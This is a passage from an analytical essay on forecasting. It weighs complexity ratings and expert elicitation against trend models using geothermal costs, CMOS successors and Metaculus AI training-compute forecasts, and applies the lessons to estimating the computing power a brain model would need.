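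The method is appealing because engineers can judge a machine's complexity from what they know about it, without guessing interest rates or subsidies in 2035. Sievert and colleagues tested it on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, and Mueller and colleagues report that the projected cost ranges overlapped by 83–100% with actual costs. This is encouraging, but overlap is an easier test than accuracy because a very wide range can overlap completely. The test also covered only three technologies, whose costs were already known when researchers developed the rating scheme. Steffen and Schmidt, who wrote the geothermal study with one other researcher, also helped write the 2024 paper, so their praise for the method is not independent.

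### The geothermal case

Mueller and colleagues applied the ratings to geothermal power, which generates electricity from underground heat. Existing "hydrothermal" plants need natural hot water and permeable rock. Enhanced systems use fracking techniques to crack the rock, and closed-loop systems circulate fluid through sealed wells. These two new types can work in more places, so supporters hope they will quickly become cheap.

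The researchers first compiled a history of all 514 geothermal plants built since 1950, 206 of which had cost data. The global experience rate was −20%, with a 90% range from −41% to −3%, so plants became more expensive as the industry gained experience. One reason is that developers used the best sites first. National rates ranged from +18% in the United States to −53% in New Zealand.

Eleven experts then rated the three types. The scores below run from 1 to 3, and higher scores suggest slower cost reductions.

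| | Project complexity | Need for customization |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrothermal | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Enhanced | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Closed-loop | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The new types need about as much customization as hydrothermal plants, or slightly less, but their projects are more complex. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the new types' global experience rates will probably be similar to the hydrothermal rate, although costs could fall faster in places with favourable geology, such as the United States. They do not turn the ratings into a distribution for the new types, so their use of the method is weaker than Sievert and colleagues intended.

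The conclusion conflicts with a 2024 International Energy Agency projection, based on a conventional expert elicitation, that geothermal costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. Even at the American rate of 18% per doubling of capacity, an 80% fall would take about eight doublings, or a 250-fold increase. The experts asked directly about costs may turn out to be too optimistic, the opposite of what happened with wind.

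A supporter of the agency's figure could reply that the new types are starting from almost nothing, so eight doublings might come quickly. The disagreement is then over which experience counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world has 15 gigawatts of old geothermal plants and 0.1 gigawatts of new ones, and then builds another 10 gigawatts of the new type. If only experience with the new type counts, capacity has doubled 6.7 times, and at an 18% experience rate the cost falls by 73%. If all geothermal experience counts, capacity has not doubled once, and the cost falls by 14%. *The structure of technological learning* finds the same for electrolysis equipment: reasonable choices about what to count give very different projections from an identical experience rate. Replacing the experts' cost estimates with ratings therefore doesn't remove judgment from the forecast, because the analyst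 still has to choose the structure of the model, and that choice can matter more than the ratings.

*Demonstration of Expert Elicitation as a Tool in Critical Technology Assessment* (Morgan, 2023) describes a pilot study in which experts assessed possible successors to CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all computer chips. Each expert chose two or three candidates from a list of twelve, judged what stage of development each had reached and estimated the cost of moving it further. The first seven experts broadly agreed that no direct replacement was likely within ten years. For three of the candidates, they estimated that a demonstration alongside existing chips would cost around $100 million and that proving commercial viability would cost around $1 billion.

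This case is closer to brain models than wind farms are, because there is no price to extrapolate. Nobody yet knows whether the experts were right. Simulations had made one candidate, the tunnel transistor, a favourite, but the improvements in real devices were small, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on calculations. Morgan advises researchers to use elicitation only for questions on which some people are experts. Many people are experts on neurons or computers, but it is less clear that anyone is an expert on how much of a neuron's detail a working brain model can leave out.

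### Forecasts of the largest AI training run

Forecasting questions about computing quantities have begun to resolve too. The Metaculus question group *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* covers the largest AI training run by various dates. A petaFLOPS-day is 8.64×10^19 FLOP, the number of operations done in a day at 10^15 per second.

For one of the dates, the crowd's median forecast was 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, with quartiles of 7,700 and 37,300. Metaculus shows a result of 13,500, which would make the forecast a good one, since that is between the quartiles and about 20% below the median. But another copy of the Metaculus page shows the same quartiles with a result of 321,000, which is 19 times the median.

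The labels don't show which date the forecast was for. This matters because computing power in the largest runs has recently grown about 3.6-fold a year, so a perfect forecast would look about 3.6 times too low if compared with the following year's result. The crowd's score suggests that 13,500 is the correct match. Both copies show a score of 26.7 on a scale where spreading the probability evenly over the whole range earns zero, and a crowd that had put most of its probability far below the true answer would be unlikely to earn a positive score. Even so, one result near the forecast's median is almost no evidence of calibration, and the crowd may have benefited from information that arrived shortly before the question closed.

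The upper tail is more informative. The crowd gave a 0.8% chance of a run above a million petaFLOPS-days. That is more than thirty times the chance of about 0.02% given by a log-normal curve through the crowd's quartiles, which has an SD of 0.51 orders of magnitude. The crowd's upper tail was also heavier than a bell curve's on the question about human-level computing power.

Other results in the group are 31,700 and 321,000. For a date whose question was still unresolved in 2024, the crowd's quartiles were 7 million and 1.1 billion petaFLOPS-days, or roughly 6×10^26 and 10^29 FLOP, with a median of about 6×10^27 FLOP. The upper quartile was more than 150 times the lower, compared with five times for the resolved question.

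The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse on a related quantity, underestimating the cost of the largest training run. Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, and the wind experts underestimated how fast costs would fall. In each case, the forecasters or their sources seem to have missed a recent acceleration or treated it as temporary.

### What carries over to a quantity nobody has measured

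The energy results favour trend models, but these models can't forecast the computing power needed for a brain model. Published estimates from different years are all estimates of one fixed quantity, so they don't form a series to extrapolate. Baumgärtner prefers statistical models for solar and wind, but says they are ill-suited to questions with too little data, where expert surveys are particularly useful. Experts are therefore needed, though Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that their cost estimates are especially poor for early-stage technologies.

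One input to the neuromorphic AI forecast, the price of computing power, has a historical record, and trend models have done well on quantities of this kind. An analyst using The Uncertain Future's method could therefore take that input from a trend model and ask experts only about the brain. The improvement would be modest. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, misjudging it by a factor of three, as forecasters did with nuclear costs, changes the date when a project can afford a brain model by about two and a half years, whereas replacing forecaster A's median requirement with B's changes it by about 24 years.

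The tendency to underestimate progress applies to only some versions of the question. Forecasters estimating how much computing power developers will need in 2040 have to predict improvements in software, and the record suggests that they may expect too little improvement. But the computing power needed to simulate every synapse at a fixed level of detail depends mainly on biology, so a history of falling prices is no reason to raise or lower that estimate.

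Overconfidence is more likely to carry over, since it appears in experts' forecasts of wind and solar costs as well as in tests of general knowledge. But the energy studies can't be used to determine how much to widen a distribution, because the forecasts were mostly off by a factor of two or three over ten years, while the medians of A and B differ by a factor of more than 60,000. Widening A's distribution by the amount that was right for solar panels would barely change the probability it gives to values near B's median.

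Sievert and colleagues' approach suggests that a better question for neuroscientists is what a brain model can leave out. They could rate, for example, how much a cell's slow chemistry affects what it does in the next second. But the method works for energy because researchers can use dozens of finished technologies to relate ratings to actual costs, and no brain models are finished. The nearest substitutes are the small-scale experiments that could also supply seed questions. If researchers estimated a small system's computing needs from cell counts before modeling it, they would learn how large the errors usually are. Carlsmith's calculation for a graphics chip came out 200,000 times too high, which suggests that these errors could be larger than any in the energy record.
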